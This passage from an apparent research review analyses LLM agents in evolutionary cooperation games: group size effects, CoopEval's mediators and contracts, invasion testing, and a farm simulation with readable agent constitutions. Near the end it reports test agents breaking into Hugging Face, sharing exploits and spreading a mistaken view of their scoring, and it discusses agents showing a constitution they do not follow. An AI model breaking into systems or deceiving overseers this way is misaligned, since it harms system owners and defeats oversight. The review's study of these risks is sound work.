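Users play in random groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds at a time. Each user then compares earnings with one other user, and is more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user earned more. The model and the instruction also each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. A user who changes either one draws a new strategy from the set for their new combination of model and instruction.

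The next table shows the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

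The public goods game shows why larger groups do worse. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so cooperating loses the player about 0.97 points instead of 0.5. Small groups also vary more in their share of collective users. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, and its members will earn more than most selfish users elsewhere. A group of 64 will practically never be all collective. Willis and colleagues think this variation kept cooperation going in the smaller groups.

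Retaliation is also much weaker here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Players see only how many others cooperated in the last round, not which ones. A player who retaliates by defecting hurts the cooperators as much as the defector.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between these results and the cooperative outcomes in populations of 12, and asks whether population size or the way strategies spread might explain it. Population size can't be the whole explanation, because there were 512 users whether they played in fours or in groups of 64. The number of agents in each game matters a great deal, and whether an agent can tell who defected probably matters too. A data buyer that deals with one seller at a time is closer to the two-player experiments, while thousands of buyers' agents sending requests to the same overloaded server are closer to the groups of 64.

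The instructions also don't fully predict behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of four, 41% of users had a Gemini model with a selfish instruction, yet welfare was 91%, because Gemini's selfish strategies limited their use of the resource enough in small groups to sustain it.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* compares repetition with other arrangements that could sustain cooperation. Its six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played one another in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points. The games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

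In the repeated version, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. The researchers also tried changing the partner every round while showing each player its new partner's record. They then applied the replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, starting with equal shares of all six models. In the following table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

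| Arrangement | All games, equal shares | All games, after selection | Prisoner's dilemma, equal shares | Prisoner's dilemma, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | – | 0.41 | – |
| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.23 | – | 0.36 | – |
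| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Selection made the single-round games even less cooperative, but in the repeated games it removed most of the remaining defection. Models that reliably cooperated earned more from one another, and their share of the population grew. Against the population that remained, Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.97 across the four games, while GPT-4o averaged 0.64 and Qwen 0.62.

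Changing partners reduced cooperation far more than the theory requires. *CoopEval* proves that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in this setting if players see enough of one another's history and δ is high enough. In practice, the models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

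The models cooperated less when they had fuller records, even though those records contained what Bendor and Swistak's norms require, including whether a partner's past defections were justified. The researchers have no selection results for games in which partners change, because each model's payoff depended on the whole mix of partners it met. A data buyer that rarely meets the same seller twice therefore shouldn't rely on the 0.99.

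A *mediator* is a third party that offers to move on a player's behalf according to a published rule. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who delegate earn 3 each. A player who doesn't delegate earns 1 against a delegator by defecting and 0 by cooperating. As long as the mediator is available, delegating is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) even in a single round. ALLC can't spread by drift, because it earns 0 against delegators, who earn 3 against each other.

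A *contract* changes the payoffs instead. If a defector must give 3 points to a partner who cooperated, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 3 = 2 points rather than 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3 rather than 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and nobody has to retaliate.

In *CoopEval*, the contract took effect only if every player accepted it, which leaves room for drift. Suppose everyone signs but would defect if another player refused. An agent that also signs, but would cooperate even without a contract, earns the same as everyone else, so it is a neutral mutant. If such agents become common, others can profit by refusing to sign and then defecting.

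Each model designed and proposed a mediator or contract, then the group voted and played under the winner. One good proposal was often enough for everybody to cooperate, which is partly why contracts did so well before selection. In a real market, somebody has to hold the money and decide whether a seller broke the contract, and neither a mediator nor a contract helps the data buyer if nobody can establish that the file was junk.

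### Why selection among given strategies is not a test of invasion

The experiments so far differ in many ways, but they have one restriction in common:

| Study | Who meets whom | What successful players pass on | What can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | models and classic strategies, in pairs | a model or a strategy | nothing, or a random player |
| Willis and colleagues (2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar | strategies from one model, in pairs | an attitude | nothing |
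| Willis and colleagues (2026) | strategies from three models, in groups of 4 or 64 | a model and an instruction | the same six combinations |
| *CoopEval* | six models, in pairs or threes | a model | nothing |

The replicator equation only changes the shares of the six models already in each population, so no new strategy designed to exploit the winners could enter. A high score after selection shows that the surviving models cooperate with one another, but not how they would respond to being exploited.

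In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, a population of only TFT players, only Forgiver players or only ALLC players would score a perfect 1.00, because everyone cooperates and averages 2 points. At δ = 0.8, a newcomer that always defects would average 1.4 points against TFT, 2.11 against Forgiver and 3 against ALLC, so it would die out in the TFT population and spread in the other two.

To test for invasion, a researcher could measure how each agent that survives selection responds to defection, calculate the best reply to the surviving mixture, and add it to the population at a small share. They could also add versions of the survivors that don't retaliate, to test for indirect invasion. *CoopEval* leaves agents built for a specific purpose to future work. Its theorem allows for bad outcomes, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement it covers.

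### Constitutions that other agents can read

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a simulation to study whether a population of AI agents would keep serving humans. New rules appear all the time in this simulation. It has 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops. In each round, every barley farm meets a hops farm, and they can make beer if both agree to trade. Each farm then gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion, which improves its chance of winning one of the 40 farms that change hands every round.

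Each farm has a *constitution*, a short list of principles in plain English. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna reads it and makes the farm's decisions. Before agreeing to trade, the model also sees the partner's constitution. A newly won farm inherits the winner's constitution.

Generosity to humans is harder to sustain than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two tit-for-tat players earn more together than two defectors do, but beer given to humans helps no farm. A farm that gives away half its beer invests only half as much as a selfish farm that trades equally well. If generous farms trade with everyone, selfish farms multiply faster and replace them.

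Generous farms could refuse to trade with selfish ones. But as long as everyone is generous, a farm that stops refusing them loses nothing, just as ALLC loses nothing among TFT players. Once enough farms have stopped, selfish farms can find partners again. Generous farms could also require their partners to refuse selfish farms, but this has the same problem, because nobody checks whether a farm enforces the new condition. Chassang proves that any finite list of such conditions can be dropped one by one, starting with the last.

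A *recursive* rule closes this gap by requiring farms to reject every partner whose constitution doesn't contain the same rule. Any farm that weakens its constitution then loses all its trade with the majority. If the enforcing farms give a share s of their beer to humans and mutants make up a share ε of the population, the enforcing farms invest (1 − s)(1 − ε) on average and the mutants at most ε. With s = 1/2, the mutants die out if they make up less than a third of the population.

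The same figures show the weakness of the rule. Selfish farms need only a third of the population to grow faster, while enforcing farms need two-thirds because they give half their beer away. In a finite population of N farms, Chassang finds these chances that a single mutant takes over:

- selfish mutant among enforcing farms: 1/(2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹
- enforcing mutant among selfish farms: ((1 − s)/(2 − s))ᴺ⁻¹

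With ten farms and s = 1/2, a single selfish farm takes over a population that uses the recursive rule about 2.6% of the time, and the reverse happens about 0.005% of the time. The recursive rule easily passes the 1/N test, since a neutral mutant would take over 10% of the time. But a selfish takeover is 512 times as likely as the reverse. If mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, the population is selfish about 99.8% of the time. The imbalance is even greater in larger populations.

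Chassang's remedy is a *pragmatic* rule that enforces and shares only when enough other farms do the same. With s = 1/2, farms using the rule can trade with everyone and give nothing away while they are in the minority. In the majority, they trade only with one another, and above two-thirds they also give beer to humans. They never grow more slowly than selfish farms. Chassang proves that when mutations are very rare and these are the only two types, the population consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half the time. The drawback is that pragmatic farms give humans nothing whenever they are outnumbered by selfish ones.

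### How the constitutions changed

Chassang tested each of four starting constitutions in ten simulations of 100 rounds. The pragmatic version was softer than the theoretical one because it required farms to give 30% even when the partner did not share, and to relax the trading conditions whenever humans had received less than 40% of the beer in the previous round.

| Starting constitution | Share of all beer that humans received | Beer that humans received | Trades completed |
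|---|---|---|---|
| Give half to humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without the same rule | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The recursive rule gave humans a larger share than simple enforcement, but hardly any more beer, because farms refused so many trades that total production fell. The pragmatic rule led to about as many refusals as the recursive rule but delivered 25% more beer to humans. The order of the results was similar when the much smaller model Qwen3-8B made the decisions.

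None of the four constitutions lasted. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with one of the first three gave humans only about 6% of their beer. Farms that had started with the pragmatic constitution gave more throughout, but their share fell too. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, even though the generosity these refusals were meant to protect had not lasted.

The way constitutions changed helps to explain this. In every round, there was a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of a farm's principles from scratch, using only what had happened in that round. The model then revised the whole list, adding useful facts such as which seeds grew best. A constitution could hold only ten principles, so farming advice could displace commitments to humans. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

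In the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues, moderate mutation supported cooperation, but the mutations picked strategies at random. If mutations mostly weaken rules, the situation is closer to the one García and Traulsen analysed, in which a strong enough mutation bias outweighs any payoff advantage. AI developers who repeatedly revise an agent's instructions to improve its earnings might unintentionally introduce this kind of bias.

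Rules can also spread without one agent replacing another. Chassang points to a case in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged exploits and plans on a message board, and later agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken idea of how their task was scored. If agents in a data market could read one another's notes, cheating might spread far faster than users change products.

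All enforcement in the farming game depends on farms seeing each other's real constitutions. The recursive rule can be stable because a farm can reject a weakened copy before the weakness affects anyone. A program that cooperates only with identical code can be stable for the same reason. If a selfish farm could display a generous constitution and follow a different one, it would trade with everyone and keep all its beer. Anthropic publishes a good deal about Claude's constitution, but Chassang notes that an outsider would struggle to check that it governs each of Claude's decisions.

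Chassang suggests that agents could judge one another by their past choices instead. This would expose a farm that keeps all its beer, but not one that shares its beer and would trade with anyone. Such a farm behaves exactly like an enforcing farm until it meets a selfish partner, so this neutral mutant, which the recursive rule kept out, could drift back into the population.
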